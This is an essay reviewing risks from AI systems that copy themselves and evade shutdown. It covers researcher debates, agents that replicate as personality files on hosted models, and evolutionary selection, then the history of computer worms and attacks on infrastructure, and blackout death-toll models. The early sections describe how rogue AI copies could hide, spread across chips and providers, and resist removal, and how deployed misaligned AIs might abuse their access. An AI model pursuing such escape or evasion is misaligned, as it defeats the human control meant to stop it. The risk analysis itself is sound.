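Ngo agreed that superintelligences could overcome all of this, and that ARA by them would be terrible. For AIs around human level or slightly above it, he worried more about the ones people deploy on purpose. While a few rogue copies struggled to survive, millions of other AIs would be doing sensitive jobs, including AI research, and some of them might be misaligned. An AI inside an important institution doesn't need to hide or to steal computing power, because people have given it what it needs.

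Ngo also thought that many people had misunderstood the origin of ARA, which researchers introduced mainly as a benchmark that was easier to measure than the dangers it roughly tracks. He reported that "Paul", presumably Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2023 ARC Evals report, regretted how much people had come to treat ARA as a threat in its own right.

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, partly agreed. He didn't find ARA very threatening by itself, but he thought showing that an AI was incapable of it was a natural way to rule out most of the direct danger. Ngo replied that this only worked because ARA was so easy. Most people could do tasks like buying computing power, he said, while the more plausible threats involve expert or superhuman hacking. Greenblatt guessed that ARA would take the skills of a decent but not amazing software engineer, and Ngo agreed that this was probably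 right. If so, an AI could become capable of ARA well before it could do anything like what MIRI fears from a superintelligence.

Ngo and Greenblatt disagreed mainly about what would happen if governments tried to slow AI down. Ngo's argument depends on rogue AIs having to keep up with companies that are advancing quickly, and if those companies stopped, the rogue AIs would have time to catch up. Ngo replied that a world able to coordinate on such a slowdown could also throttle the rogue AIs. He compared worrying about them to worrying about North Korea's weapons while the United States and China race to build something far more destructive. Greenblatt thought it might be considerably harder to cut off rogue AIs than to slow the companies. He guessed that powerful rogue AIs might make a serious slowdown 20 per cent less likely to work. On that view, rogue AIs could be dangerous without defeating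 anyone, because they could make a pause harder to sustain.

Other commenters suggested that rogue AIs might overtake AI companies by stealing their latest models or hijacking most of the internet. Stealing a leading model would certainly make rogue AIs more capable. Hijacking most of the internet would help much less, because an AI can run few copies outside data centres, and data centre owners have a strong financial reason to notice when somebody else is using their chips.

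### Hard to eliminate, and still not a takeover

Hjalmar Wijk, who also co-wrote the ARC Evals report, answered Ngo on the narrower question of survival. He thought AIs of roughly human ability might be difficult to shut down completely in a world like 2024's, even if governments made a concerted effort. Suitable chips are spread around the world and nobody tracks them all, so some would probably remain within reach of an AI with money, especially if countries had different rules. The AIs could also work in many small, separate groups, so that finding one wouldn't expose the rest. Wijk pointed to insurgencies and hacker networks, which states have often failed to eliminate even with large resources. He thought none of this would require superhuman ability, although many parts would be hard.

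Wijk didn't think rogue AIs could get 5 per cent of the world's GPUs or compete with a well-funded company, and he expected their position to worsen as people handled newer chips more carefully. He agreed that a takeover or significant damage would probably require much greater abilities, many more resources, or AIs that people had already put to aggressive use in places such as the military. He also said he wasn't arguing that fairly dumb agents causing a massive disaster by copying themselves should be a main concern.

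Ngo and Wijk can therefore both be right. Even a thousandth of the world's AI chips could run many thousands of copies, which would amount to a serious criminal organisation. But it would face billions of people and a much larger number of AIs working for them. Human insurgencies are also a mixed comparison, since most that survive for decades never take over a country.

Greenblatt and Wijk did agree on an important limit to ARA tests. Wijk had suggested that an AI that couldn't avoid shutdown on its own was probably not a threat. Greenblatt objected that such an AI might still do serious harm using the access its developer had given it, and Wijk accepted that his argument covered only AIs operating independently. Later in 2024, according to Air and colleagues, METR introduced a separate "rogue replication" threat model for independent agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown.

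One commenter on Segerie's post expected the worst damage to stay online. Without widespread robots, the commenter didn't think ARA would necessarily lead to a general loss of control, but thought it might wreck trust in computers, banks and connected devices, perhaps on the scale of a major solar flare. That would be a large-scale disaster, and whether it could get worse depends on how long societies can manage without those systems.

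### Copies that run on other people's models

*Personality Self-Replicators*, a 2026 forum post, describes an agent that can copy itself without copying its model's weights, which much of this debate assumes a rogue AI must do. OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent harness, lets people define an agent's personality and instructions in a few text files totaling about 50 kilobytes. The agent sends requests to a model that a company runs on its own servers, so to copy itself it only has to put those files on another computer and start the harness there. The files are more than two million times smaller than the 119 gigabytes that Air and colleagues' largest model had to move, and the new computer doesn't need a GPU.

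This makes a new copy almost free to start and lets it use the most capable models available without anyone stealing them, but the copy has to pay for every request. The post lists several ways to shut such agents down: hosting companies can close their servers, AI companies can block their requests, and payment services can cut off their money. An AI company that learned to recognise the agents could stop huge numbers of them at once, raising the deletion rate far above any in the example.

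Agents can also switch to another company's model or to an open-weight one. According to the post, shutting an agent down would therefore range from simple to very difficult, depending on where it runs and which model it uses. The post gives the example of Emotet, a family of malicious software. Authorities from eight countries seized its servers in 2021, but it was spreading again within a year. People ran Emotet, though, and an agent on its own might recover less well.

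A personality may not be tied to a particular model either. In *Persona self replication experiment*, another 2026 forum post, the experimenters trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to support a persona found in online communities. The persona then directed its own transfer to an ordinary copy of GPT-4o and to Llama 3.3, a quite different model, and the results closely resembled the original. This shows that a persona can move between models when people set up the transfer, but not that it could do so while companies were trying to stop it.

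*Personality Self-Replicators* expects scams, phishing, spam and wasted computing power, at a greater scale and a lower cost than human criminals can manage. It compares the agents to computer viruses, which cause expensive damage but don't threaten civilisation, and considers them less likely than true rogue AI to cause a catastrophe. But they could arrive sooner, because they need much less ability. As open-weight models improve, the difference between copying a personality and copying a whole AI will shrink, and AI companies will lose their power to cut the agents off.

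### What selection would favour

Segerie's long-term worry depends on evolution turning a nuisance into something worse. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophy paper, lists the biologist Richard Lewontin's minimal conditions for natural selection: individuals must differ, the differences must affect how many copies they leave, and the copies must inherit those differences. Ordinary copies of an AI inherit everything but hardly differ, because computers copy files exactly. *Adaptive Agentic Worms Are Here*, a 2026 forum post, makes this point about the laboratory worm that Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built for *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*. The worm's agents adapted to each machine they attacked, but their software stayed the same from one generation to the next. The post warns that somebody may add variation and set off true Darwinian evolution.

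Evolution of this kind could be fast. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that the limits on biological evolution don't apply to AI agents, because people can retrain them and rewrite their software almost at will, and because agents can pass on huge amounts of information quickly. But Ngo thought the selection argument fairly weak. He had argued on Twitter that evolution is very slow compared with deliberate design, which is how AI companies make their systems. Segerie agreed that evolution is much slower than design. He also expected the open-source community to do much of the improving, by making models smaller and easier to run for ordinary commercial reasons.

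Who controls the copying matters a great deal. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) assumes that people will at first decide which AIs get computing power, and therefore which lineages grow. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) distinguish "breeder" settings, where people control the process, from open "ecosystem" settings, and call for measurable thresholds to tell when an AI system has become too able to evolve. A rogue population would be in an ecosystem setting. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) report in *Reply to Boudry* that their critic Boudry agrees uncontrolled AI evolution would be a grave threat but thinks they exaggerate how near it is. They begin their answer with the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty about a serious threat does not justify delaying cost-effective measures against it.

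Selection wouldn't necessarily favour hostile AIs. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models AIs that spend some of their resources on serving people alongside AIs that spend everything on copying themselves. In some conditions selection favours a mixture, because it grows faster in the long run than either type alone, but in others it favours only AIs that don't serve people. Rogue copies may survive most easily by avoiding attention. A copy that quietly earns a little money might last for years, whereas shutting down a hospital would give people a strong reason to hunt for the copy responsible and any others like it. The pressure to survive could therefore make catastrophic damage less likely, at least until the copies were strong enough to withstand attempts to remove them.

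Even people on Segerie's side are uncertain whether rogue AIs would ever get that strong. Épiphanie Gedeon, who planned further work on the subject with him, could imagine many scenarios in which a rogue AI stagnates. Her main concern was that it would be extremely hard to shut down once released, even if it could barely adapt at first. A commenter on *Adaptive Agentic Worms Are Here* similarly expected worms that run on small open-weight models to hit the least secure networks first and cause real financial losses, though perhaps not much larger than those from conventional attacks.

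## The historical record: computer worms and attacks on infrastructure

Ordinary computer worms have no intelligence, yet several have done billions of dollars in damage, enough to count as large-scale disasters. How people stopped and repaired that damage is more useful for judging the risk of worse harm.

### How worms spread and what stops them

On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student, released the first worm to disrupt the internet. The internet then had about 60,000 computers, mostly at universities and research centres. According to the US Congress's audit office (GAO 1989), the worm had reached thousands of them by early the next morning and clogged them with copies of itself. The usual figure of 6,000 infected computers extrapolates to the whole internet from an estimate that the worm had infected a tenth of the computers at MIT. A Harvard researcher who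 asked users directly thought 1,000 to 3,000 was more accurate, and put the losses at between $100,000 and $10 million.

University experts analyzed the worm and had posted fixes by late the following night. Most sites were clean by Friday evening, two days after the release. Many had disconnected from the internet to protect themselves, which also cut them off from news of the fixes. The worm did no permanent damage, but experts told GAO that with a few changes it could have erased files, or altered them for weeks without anyone noticing.

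Code Red, a worm that attacked Microsoft web servers in July 2001, is a well-documented example of how an epidemic grows and levels off. Moore, Shannon and claffy (2002), in *Code-Red*, tracked it by watching a large block of internet addresses for unexpected traffic. Each infected machine tried addresses at random, and the number of infected machines doubled about every 37 minutes. At first, almost every vulnerable machine that a copy found was still uninfected, so growth was exponential. As the worm spread, its copies wasted more and more of their attempts on machines that already had it. A simple model describes this:

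new infections per minute = r × infected machines × share of vulnerable machines still uninfected

A doubling time of 37 minutes gives an r of about 0.019. With 360,000 vulnerable machines, the model predicts the following:

| Share of vulnerable machines infected | Hours since the share was 1 per cent | New infections per minute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 per cent | 0 | about 70 |
| 10 per cent | 2.1 | about 600 |
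| 50 per cent | 4.1 | about 1,700 |
| 90 per cent | 6.0 | about 600 |
| 99 per cent | 8.2 | about 70 |

The total number of infected machines therefore follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then steeply, then flattening as the worm runs out of machines to infect. The model is crude, but its peak of 1,700 infections a minute is close to the peak of just over 2,000 that Moore and colleagues measured. Code Red infected more than 359,000 machines in under 14 hours. It stopped spreading at midnight only because its author had programmed it to switch to attacking the White House website. The estimated cost, including later versions, was more than $2.6 billion.

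Code Red could exploit only one flaw, and Microsoft had released a patch to fix it more than three weeks before the main outbreak. Installing the patch permanently protected a machine from the worm. When Code Red started spreading again on 1 August, it infected about 275,000 machines on the first day, nearly a quarter fewer than in July. Moore and colleagues attributed the drop to patching. They also checked a random 10,000 of the original victims every day and found that owners were slow to act, despite heavy news coverage. Only 32 per cent of the machines had the patch before the second outbreak, and the share then rose to 64 per cent.

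The faster people clean infected machines, the less patching it takes to end a worm epidemic. Early in the Code Red outbreak, each copy of the worm infected another machine about every 53 minutes. If owners had taken a day on average to clean a machine, each copy would have infected about 27 others before it was removed, and more than 96 per cent of vulnerable machines would have needed the patch before the epidemic shrank. If cleaning had taken an hour, patching about 11 per cent would have been enough.

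Some later worms could exploit several flaws, but their creators still had to choose the flaws in advance. According to Guan and colleagues, patching those flaws has so far been enough to interrupt the spread of every worm. Patching would be much less effective against an attacker that could find a different way into each machine, because no single patch would protect a machine from it.

### Ten minutes in January 2003

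The fastest worms spread before people can patch anything. Slammer, also called Sapphire, began spreading on 25 January 2003. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimates that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute, and that the worm infected more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. The paper counts at least 75,000 infected machines.

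The worm's speed follows from simple arithmetic. Each copy tried an average of about 4,000 addresses a second, out of roughly 4.3 billion. If 75,000 of those belonged to vulnerable machines, or about one in 57,000, each copy would find one about every 14 seconds. That implies a doubling time of about 10 seconds, close to what Moore and colleagues measured. The match would be closer if there were somewhat more vulnerable machines than they could count.

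Slammer had no destructive instructions, but it overloaded networks, which led to cancelled flights and cash machine failures. Estimates at the time put the cost at around $1 billion. The worm also got into the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio and knocked out a safety display for nearly five hours, although the reactor was already shut down and the operators had a backup.

Microsoft had released a patch six months before Slammer spread. Many sites began blocking the worm's traffic within an hour, which eased the congestion but came far too late to prevent infections. Removing the worm was much easier, and people cleared up most of the disruption within days. IT World Canada quotes an expert who said that people only had to restart the server, patch it or close off the route the worm used.

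Moore and colleagues warned that a more sophisticated worm could have stopped sending conspicuous traffic after ten minutes and stayed hidden on the machines it had infected. Defenders might then have needed hours or days just to identify the attack, and might never have found some of those machines.

### A worm that lasted and a worm that destroyed

Conficker, which appeared in November 2008, came closer to that possibility. *Conficker and beyond*, a study of the worm, drew on reports that it had infected between 7 million and 15 million machines over several months. Such counts can be too high. During Code Red's second outbreak, researchers saw two million internet addresses spreading the worm in two weeks but never more than 143,000 in any ten-minute period, largely because many computers change their address. No good figure exists for Conficker's cost, but a rough estimate from 2009,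 based on earlier attacks, went as high as $9.1 billion.

Conficker linked the computers it infected into a botnet, a network that one person can command. A coalition of companies and researchers blocked the web addresses through which the worm's author could have sent orders. The Conficker Working Group's *Lessons Learned* (2010) says the coalition's biggest success was keeping the author from controlling the botnet, and credits the cooperation of ICANN, the body that coordinates internet names. Removing the worm was much harder. *Post-mortem of a Zombie* reports that nearly a million machines were still infected six years after defenders took over the worm's control channel, even though the attackers had abandoned it.

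Conficker became something like Segerie's endemic virus without any intelligence, and it did not cause a catastrophe. This counts against the idea that spreading by hacking is enough for one. But Conficker could do nothing new without outside instructions, and defenders blocked those instructions. An AI that made its own decisions on each machine would not have this weakness.

WannaCry, a ransomware worm, infected hundreds of thousands of computers within days in May 2017. It scrambled victims' files so that the attacker could demand payment for restoring them. On the first day, Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, noticed that the worm tried to contact an unregistered web address, and he registered it. The address turned out to be an off switch, because copies that got an answer from it stopped spreading. Estimates of the total cost run to about $4 billion, and it would have been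 higher if the worm's author hadn't included the switch.

NotPetya followed in June 2017 and had no such switch. It looked like ransomware, but its makers built it to destroy data. Several Western governments blamed Russian military intelligence. It entered through an update to Ukrainian accounting software, then spread through company networks in seconds or minutes. Nobody has a reliable count of the infected machines. Guan and colleagues put the damage at more than $10 billion. Months before either worm struck, Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw they both used, but NotPetya could still reach some patched machines with stolen passwords.

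The shipping company Maersk, which handled nearly a fifth of the world's container trade, lost most of its computer systems to NotPetya. Staff rebuilt 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in about ten days while others handled cargo by hand. They were lucky to recover so quickly, because only one copy of the data that controlled access to the network survived, in Ghana, where a power cut had taken it offline before the attack. NotPetya stopped spreading because it moved mainly within connected company networks, where it quickly ran out of machines it could reach.

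NotPetya was far more destructive than Conficker but much shorter-lived, and no worm has been both highly destructive and long-lived on a large scale. A worm that disables the computers it infects can no longer spread from them, and the damage gives people an urgent reason to disconnect everything. An attacker could avoid this by having the worm spread quietly before doing any damage. At worst, such an attack might be much more destructive than NotPetya, but the worm would have to stay hidden on a very large number of machines until then.

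### Attacks on physical systems

Damaging a power station or a factory takes more than getting into its computers. Stuxnet, a worm that security researchers discovered in 2010, infected roughly 100,000 computers but damaged equipment at only one known site, Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It destroyed about 1,000 of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. The United States and Israel reportedly built the worm, spent years preparing it, and tested it on similar centrifuges. Iran replaced the broken centrifuges and kept enriching uranium.

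The career advice organisation 80,000 Hours uses Stuxnet to show what human hackers can already do, and argues that a very capable AI could probably hack almost any system. Even if that is right, hacking a system is different from making it destroy itself. Stuxnet infected 100,000 computers, but in almost all cases it did no physical harm, because its makers had designed it for the equipment at Natanz.

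Other attacks have interrupted services without doing much physical damage:

| Attack | Who lost service | For how long | How service returned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ukrainian power companies, December 2015 | about 225,000 electricity customers | up to 6 hours | staff operated switches by hand |
| Kyiv substation, December 2016 | about a fifth of the city's electricity supply | about 1 hour | staff switched to manual control |
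| Colonial Pipeline, United States, May 2021 | fuel users along the East Coast | about 5 days | the company restarted the pipeline |
| Heating company in Lviv, Ukraine, January 2024 | more than 600 apartment buildings | nearly 2 days | engineers repaired the faulty settings |

The attackers behind the 2015 power cut had been inside the companies' computer networks for six months or more. They used the time to learn how the control systems worked, and they operated some of the controls themselves during the attack. Customers had power again the same day, but the companies had to run parts of their grids by hand for much longer.

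In 2016 the attackers used software that did more of the work automatically. The power cut was shorter, but they may have intended more damage. Joe Slowik, then at the industrial security company Dragos, concluded in 2019 that they had also tried to disable protective equipment, so that machinery might break when engineers restored the power. Mistakes in the software made that part of the attack fail.

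An attack on a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017 also did less harm than it could have. The attackers got into the system that shuts the plant down when conditions become dangerous. If they had disabled it, an accident could have killed people. But an error in their software triggered a shutdown, which led to the attack's discovery. Even well-funded teams that have studied their target for months make mistakes with industrial equipment, because they can rarely rehearse on the real plant.

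The Colonial Pipeline attackers didn't need any of this knowledge. The pipeline carries about 45 per cent of the fuel used on the US East Coast. A criminal group infected the company's business computers with ransomware, and the company shut the pipeline down, partly because it didn't know how far the attackers had got. Panic buying then emptied thousands of filling stations. The company paid the attackers about $4.4 million. A crude attack can therefore stop an essential service if the operator no longer trusts its systems. The pipeline was undamaged, though, so the company could restart it within days.

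### Poland, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and very cold weather, attackers struck more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, compares the attacks to arson because their only purpose was destruction. The attackers damaged control equipment at the wind and solar farms, and the grid company lost contact with the farms, but they kept producing electricity. CERT Polska found that the Polish grid would have remained stable even if all of them had stopped.

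Intruders had been in the heat plant's network as early as March 2025 and again late in the year, though CERT Polska couldn't confirm that they were the same people both times. They stole information about the plant and got accounts that let them move freely through its systems. When they launched software to wipe its computers, the plant's security software blocked it, and customers kept their heating. A senior minister said the attacks had come "very close" to causing a blackout for almost 500,000 people.

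CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) describes a previously unrecognised attack on a smaller plant, which heats the homes of 50,000 people. The attackers spent 11 days studying the plant and then shut down a steam turbine and the water treatment system. According to The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*, they also changed passwords and settings to slow repairs. On the morning of the shutdown, staff began restoring the systems about two hours after the attackers started work, while the attackers were still inside the network.

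The staff reset the controllers and reloaded their programs from backups. The shutdown was brief, and no customers lost heat or electricity. CERT Polska reports that the plant at first blamed a contractor's mistake, because maintenance was under way at the time. Operators could undo the attack without understanding it, but they needed working backups and people on site who knew the plant.

The attacks on Poland's wind and solar farms and the larger plant were formally attributed in July 2026 to the FSB, Russia's security service. They are a useful test of ability because the attackers were skilled, had months to prepare at one target, and wanted to do damage in the middle of winter. The attackers still didn't cut off anyone's heating or electricity. But one group's failure doesn't prove that such attacks can't work, and the outcome at the larger plant depended heavily on one piece of security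 software.

### Bigger failures with no attacker

On 19 July 2024 an accident caused far more disruption than most of these attacks. The security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed machines needed someone to repair them in person. Most of the affected machines were working again within about a week. The insurance company Parametrix estimated that the largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion.

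The CrowdStrike update reached more computers than WannaCry without spreading from one to another, because customers already trusted the company to change their machines. NotPetya's makers had used a similar route on a smaller scale. An attacker who controls a widely used update may therefore not need code that copies itself. They could also do more lasting damage than CrowdStrike did by accident, since the crashed computers still had their data and the company quickly explained how to fix them.

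The other accident was a blackout on 28 April 2025, when mainland Spain and Portugal lost all electricity, affecting nearly 60 million people. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that the collapse took about 90 seconds and that restoring the grid took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) reports that the last customers waited around 17 hours.

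ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, calls the blackout in Spain on 28 April 2025 the most severe in Europe in over 20 years. Spain's grid operator had ruled out a cyberattack by the next day, according to *Blackout in Spain*, a study of the emergency services. An expert panel later examined the causes for ENTSO-E's report, *28 April 2025 Blackout*, and found many interacting problems with voltage control, which led one generator after another to disconnect.

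The blackout affected more than 200 times as many people as the number of customers who lost power in the 2015 attack in Ukraine. An attacker who understood the grid well enough might set off a similar chain of disconnections without breaking into every power station, so a brief, enormous blackout might be easier to cause than the Ukrainian attacks suggest. But such a chain reaction mostly switches equipment off instead of destroying it, which is why engineers could restore power to two countries in less than a day. To keep the power off for months, an attacker would have to break equipment that is slow to replace, or keep undoing the engineers' work.

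### How many people died

The 2025 Iberian blackout officially killed eight people, half of them through causes such as fires or generator fumes. Official counts tend to miss indirect deaths, so in *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026) used deaths from 2010 to 2024 to predict how many people would have died that week without the blackout. They estimated that Spain had 167 more deaths than expected on the day of the blackout and the two days after, with a plausible range of 28 to 300. Women aged 85 and over accounted for more than half of the increase.

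They found no clear increase in deaths in Portugal, or in Spain over the full week. One possible explanation is that the blackout brought forward the deaths of some very frail people by a few days. Longer periods also include more ordinary days, which makes a small effect harder to see. Taken at face value, 167 deaths is about one for every 290,000 people in Spain, compared with at least one in ten people worldwide for a global catastrophe.

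The weather was mild that day, and other blackouts have been deadlier for their size. Konstantinoudis and Riou cite a study that linked the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States to a 122 per cent increase in accidental deaths and a 25 per cent increase in other deaths. After a typhoon cut power in the Tokyo area in 2019, deaths rose by about 11 per cent over three days. An attack timed for a cold spell, like the one in Poland, could therefore kill considerably more people than the same attack in spring.

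The clearest evidence that hacking has killed people comes from ransomware attacks on hospitals. McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, three US health economists, compared patients who were in hospital during an attack with similar patients at other times. They estimated that attacks between 2016 and 2021 killed between 42 and 67 people covered by Medicare, the US public insurance scheme mainly for people over 65. About 3 in 100 Medicare patients in hospital normally die there, but about 4 in 100 died during an attack. The estimate leaves out most younger patients, other countries and every attack since 2021, so the true total is higher.

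Individual deaths are hard to attribute to cyberattacks. In 2020 a woman died after an attack on a hospital in Düsseldorf forced her ambulance to go to another city, but prosecutors concluded that she would probably have died anyway. After a 2024 attack on a company that ran blood tests for London hospitals, one hospital trust found that a long wait for a test result had contributed to a patient's death. WannaCry disrupted hospitals across England, but a 2019 study by Ghafur and colleagues found no increase in deaths at the infected ones.

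Hospitals cope by postponing operations, sending ambulances elsewhere and going back to paper. These measures work only if the disruption is local or short. If every hospital in a country lost its computers at once, there would be nowhere to send the ambulances, and the death rate might rise much more than it did in the attacks researchers have studied.

### Why worse attacks may be possible

Cyberattacks may have killed few people partly because few attackers wanted to kill anyone. Criminals need victims who can pay, and too much attention hurts their business. The group that attacked Colonial Pipeline said publicly it only wanted money. Another group crippled Ireland's health service in 2021 and then gave it the decryption key for free, although restoring all the systems took about four months. States that could attack infrastructure also have to worry about retaliation. A rogue AI might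 not have these reasons for restraint, and neither would somebody who wanted destruction for its own sake.

But lack of motive can't be the whole explanation. Russia has tried hard to cut off Ukraine's electricity since its full-scale invasion in 2022, and it has some of the world's most experienced hackers. Yet it has done most of the damage with missiles and drones, which destroy equipment that engineers can't restore from a backup. This suggests that even a determined state with skilled hackers struggles to keep a country's power off by hacking alone.

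The absence of a global catastrophe so far is also weaker evidence than it may seem. If the risk had been 5 per cent every year since the Morris worm, there would still have been about a one in seven chance of getting through 38 years without one. The size of past events is more reassuring, because a global catastrophe would be many thousands of times larger than even the deadliest of them. But both kinds of evidence come from attacks that people designed, so they may be of little use in predicting what a new kind of attacker would do.

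Attackers have had to choose between attacks that spread widely and attacks that fit their target. Guan and colleagues point out that expert teams could tailor an attack to a particular system, but this took so much time and money that they did it only for valuable targets. Worms could reach huge numbers of machines cheaply, but they could use only the methods programmed into them. The attacks in Poland were somewhat inflexible too. Those on the wind and solar farms were partly automated, and when the automated part failed against one device, it didn't go on to the others in the same part of the network.

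An AI agent could in principle adapt to each target, as the worm that Guan and colleagues built did in the laboratory. Industrial sites differ widely, so causing physical damage at thousands of them would mean repeating something like the work behind Stuxnet thousands of times. There are too few human experts to do that, but a sufficiently skilled AI might be able to do it by running many copies of itself. The copies would still need accurate information about each plant and would have few chances to practise. Operators could also switch to manual control, and the copies would have to do damage that those operators couldn't repair within hours or days.

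## Models of long infrastructure failures and of stopping a spreading AI

Blackouts that end within a day kill a tiny share of the people they affect. A global catastrophe means at least 820 million deaths, and no power failure has killed close to that many. Estimates of the effects of a much longer failure therefore come from models, comparisons with the past and, in the best-known case, a novel.

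### How wide an outage would have to be

The death toll of an outage is the number of people who lose power multiplied by the share of them who die. The table shows how many people would have to lose power for 820 million to die.

| Share of affected people who die | People who would have to lose power |
| --- | --- |
| 90 per cent | about 910 million |
| two-thirds | about 1.2 billion |
| 25 per cent | about 3.3 billion |
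| 10 per cent | everyone on Earth |

Witnesses have told the US Congress that a year-long blackout might kill 90 per cent of Americans. If they were right, a nationwide blackout would kill just over 300 million of the country's roughly 340 million people. That would probably be the deadliest event in history, but it would kill less than 4 per cent of humanity. To kill a tenth of humanity, an attacker would have to cause year-long blackouts in several large countries at once, although their grids use different equipment and many are not connected to each other.

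This sum leaves out deaths in countries that keep their power but buy grain, fertiliser or medicine from countries that have lost it. It also treats everyone who loses power as equally vulnerable. Roughly 700 million people have no electricity today, and many of them grow much of their own food.

### What stops working, and when

In 2008 a commission set up by Congress reported on electromagnetic pulse (EMP), a burst of energy from a nuclear explosion high above the ground that can damage electronics over a wide area. A passage quoted in The National Interest's *Millions of Americans Could Die* lists what the commission thought depended on electricity, including water, food, fuel, communications, transport, payments and emergency services. Many of these also depend on each other. For example, power stations need fuel, and the pumps that move fuel need power.

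Stored supplies delay the effects. These times are rough and vary a lot from place to place:

| Service | What it needs | How long it lasts without power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Card payments | shop terminals and data networks | minutes to hours |
| Fuel from filling stations | electric pumps | stops at once without a generator |
| Mobile phones | masts with batteries or generators | hours, sometimes days |
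| Tap water | electric pumps that refill storage tanks | hours to a few days |
| Hospitals | fuel deliveries for their generators | a few days |
| Food in cities | lorries, fuel, orders and payments | about three days |
| Insulin | refrigeration and new deliveries | about a month once it is warm |

The figure for food comes from William Graham, who chaired the commission. He told the House Armed Services Committee in July 2008 that the commission had estimated about three days, according to the hearing transcript, *Threat Posed by Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Attack* (2009).

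People can survive for about three days without water, and usually for several weeks without food. The first people to die in an outage would mostly be those who rely on medical machines, heating or regular treatment. Dirty water would probably start to kill many more within a week or two, and starvation within a month or two. An outage would therefore kill a large share of a healthy population only if it lasted for months and emergency deliveries of food and clean water also failed.

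### Ninety-three million people in the dark

*Business Blackout* (2015), a report by the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge, models a large cyberattack on the US grid. In the scenario, malicious software stays hidden in the control rooms of power stations in the north-eastern United States until a chosen day, then damages 50 generators. The attack cuts power to 93 million people in fifteen states and Washington DC. Some areas get it back within 24 hours, while others wait for weeks.

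The blackout shuts down factories and businesses responsible for 32 per cent of the country's economic production, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Cyber attack on U.S. power grid reveals potentially catastrophic impact* (2015). The total cost is $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version, where the attack disables 100 generators. Lincoln Daily News' *Cyber attack on U.S. power grid could cost economy $1 trillion* adds that these losses build up over five years. Lloyd's expects deaths to rise as health and safety systems fail, but gives no figure in its announcement.

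The costs come from an economic model, so other researchers can check them, but the damage to the generators is an assumption. The scenario's developers considered it technologically possible, and likely enough to count among the once-in-200-years events that insurers should prepare for. Even if all 93 million people died, the toll would be just over 1 per cent of humanity. The scenario describes a very expensive large-scale disaster well, but a global catastrophe would require something many times larger.

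### The claim that 90 per cent of Americans would die

At the 2008 hearing, Congressman Roscoe Bartlett described an advance copy of *One Second After*, a novel about an EMP attack on the United States. In the novel, after a year without infrastructure, 90 per cent of Americans are dead and only 25,000 people are alive in New York City. Bartlett asked whether this was realistic. Graham replied that it was "in the correct range", but added that there was no experience of a country of 300 million people losing its infrastructure.

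Graham's reason was that about 30 million people, a tenth of the population at the time, was probably the number who could survive in "a basically rural economy". That is roughly how many people lived in the United States in 1860. The comparison is a sensible starting point, but the estimate could be too high, because most Americans now lack the horses, hand tools and farming skills that people had in 1860, or too low, because they have better seeds, large stores of grain, millions of vehicles and a world outside that could send help. Graham didn't work through these differences in his answer.

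Lowell Wood, a physicist on the commission, made a similar claim with a different date. The National Interest quotes him as saying that the commission expected tens of millions of deaths, or perhaps far more, if the power stayed off for more than a year. He said the country would have only what it had in the 1880s and that "Most Americans will die". The United States had about 50 million people in 1880, so changing the comparison date by 20 years adds about 20 million people to the implied number of survivors.

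Power Magazine's *Expert* reports that James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, told a Senate committee in 2015 that one estimate had two-thirds of Americans dying within about a year and another had 90 per cent. He credited both estimates to the commission's 2008 report, but the passage The National Interest quotes from that report says only that "many people may ultimately die". The 90 per cent figure is best read as a number from a novel that an expert endorsed. It could still be roughly right, but it is much weaker evidence than the result of a model would be.

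According to AlterNet's *The Next Fake Threat* (2005), the physicist Richard Garwin and Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, also doubted the commission's claim that a small nuclear device could produce as strong a pulse as a thermonuclear weapon. Their doubt is about what might cause a blackout and doesn't affect how many people would die in one.

For a hacker, the more important question is whether equipment would break. Graham pointed out that the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States damaged nothing because protective systems disconnected the equipment in time, and that power returned within two days. He feared that an EMP would destroy the protective systems and then the large transformers, which Bartlett said would take about a year and a half to replace. To cause the blackout Graham feared, hackers would have to do the same physical damage through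 software at a very large number of sites.

### Growing food without industry

David Denkenberger, Turchin's co-author, helped found the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which studies how people could eat after a global catastrophe, including a worldwide loss of electricity and industry from a cyberattack or some other cause. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers, Denkenberger and colleagues, 2024) uses a statistical model to estimate how far harvests of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat would fall without fertiliser, pesticides and farm machinery.

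They found that yields would fall by 15 to 37 per cent in the first year, depending on the crop, if farmers rationed the supplies they had left. Once those ran out, yields would be 35 to 48 per cent below normal. Some places in Europe, Asia and the Americas could lose up to 75 per cent, while most African countries would lose much less.

These numbers come from analysis, and they are hard to reconcile with 90 per cent of people starving because farms had failed. About a third of the calories in the world's crops now go to animals, and people could eat much of that instead. But the model covers growing food, and a city can starve while there is plenty of grain a thousand kilometres away. The death toll would depend heavily on whether people could still move food, share it out and clean their water, which is hard to predict from crop yields.

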